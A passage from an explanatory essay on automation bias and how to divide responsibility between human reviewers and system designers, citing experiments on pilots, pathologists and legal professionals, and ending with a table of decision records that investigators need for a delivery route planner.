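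The two views are fairly close. Jovchevski and colleagues don't count evidence as accessible if poor design or a heavy workload puts it out of reach in practice. They also exclude mistakes caused by an unreasonable workload from automation bias. The main disagreement is therefore about what a reviewer could reasonably have noticed. Their standard is what someone with the right expertise could recognize with "optimal cognitive effort", which is demanding because few people can manage that effort at the end of a 12-hour shift.

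Experiments support giving designers some of the blame. In a simulated engine fire that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, an automated checklist instructed pilots to shut down the engine that wasn't burning. Three quarters did, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. RoboLeader's users accepted far fewer wrong detours when its designers added a short reason. If a different display prevents most of the mistakes, it is hard to blame them all on careless reviewers.

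Strong automation bias is harder to identify. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment in which 28 pathology experts made 560 estimates of tumor cells with help from AI. The experts abandoned their own assessments for the AI's in 67 cases, which made 38 estimates worse and 29 better. That difference could be due to chance, and an expert couldn't know in advance whether switching would help. Time pressure didn't make harmful switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

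A skeptic could argue that some of these experts were sensibly deferring to a system they considered more reliable than themselves. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's performance justifies, however unsure the person feels. In their example, a loan officer accepts an AI's high-risk rating despite knowing that its data underrepresents applicants with irregular incomes. The example is convincing because the officer knows about a specific weakness. A dispatcher makes the same mistake by approving a dirt road after heavy rain, knowing that the planner has no information about mud. If someone knows of no such weakness, it is unfair to judge their deference by how the case turned out, just as it is unfair to judge a route by one crash.

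Some people defer to software because doing so protects them. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers. Many doubted that risk-assessment tools were especially reliable but preferred to use them because this reduced their professional risk. The remedy in such cases is to change the incentives. If dispatchers have to justify every route they reject but none they approve, training about automation bias probably won't help much.

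In the Austin school bus case, the remote assistant bears some responsibility if the image clearly showed the flashing lights and they had enough time to look. The company also bears some because of how it worded the question. Blaming the assistant before knowing what was on the screen would be premature.

A fair investigation should establish whether the reviewer had the evidence, enough time to use it and the authority to choose another route. If any of these was missing, most of the responsibility for the failed review belongs to whoever designed or staffed it.

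### What to record

Investigators can answer these questions only if the system recorded the decision as it happened. In the delivery truck example, suppose the planner proposed switching to A at 8:15.

| Record | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and their times | 3-minute delay on C, reported at 8:10; hazard data for A from 7:55 | Whether data was missing or out of date |
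| Software and map versions | Planner 4.2, map released on 3 October | Whether an update changed the route |
| Weight and limits | Weight of 2, set by the fleet manager on 1 March; no risk limit | Who set the trade-off |
| Rejected alternatives | B and C, each scoring 47 against A's 46 | Whether a safer route was available and how close the decision was |
| Notice shown | A copy of the dispatcher's screen | What the dispatcher could have known |
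| Reviewer's response | Accepted after 40 seconds, with a deadline of 8:17 and six other requests waiting | Whether the dispatcher had time to check |

The restoration test described earlier needs the actual input values, because a link to a live traffic feed will soon point to different ones. The copy of the screen matters because a planner's files may contain a warning that never appeared on the dispatcher's display, and it would be wrong to blame the dispatcher for missing it.

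The record should also list the reviewer's options, because accepting a route is weak evidence that the reviewer agreed with it if the only alternative was to cancel the delivery. The vehicle should log the path it took, since the driver may have left the approved route before a crash.

Many US states allow two years or more to file an injury claim, so a company that deletes its logs after six months may destroy the evidence before anyone files. But keeping logs of every trip for years creates a detailed history of where people went, which is a serious privacy risk. A reasonable compromise is to keep full records of crashes, reported hazards and switches that raised risk, and to delete most other records sooner.

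The company that holds these records may also be the one at fault. As soon as the planner creates a record, the company could send a digital fingerprint of it to an outside body. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal the trip, but it would let an investigator check later whether anyone had altered the record.
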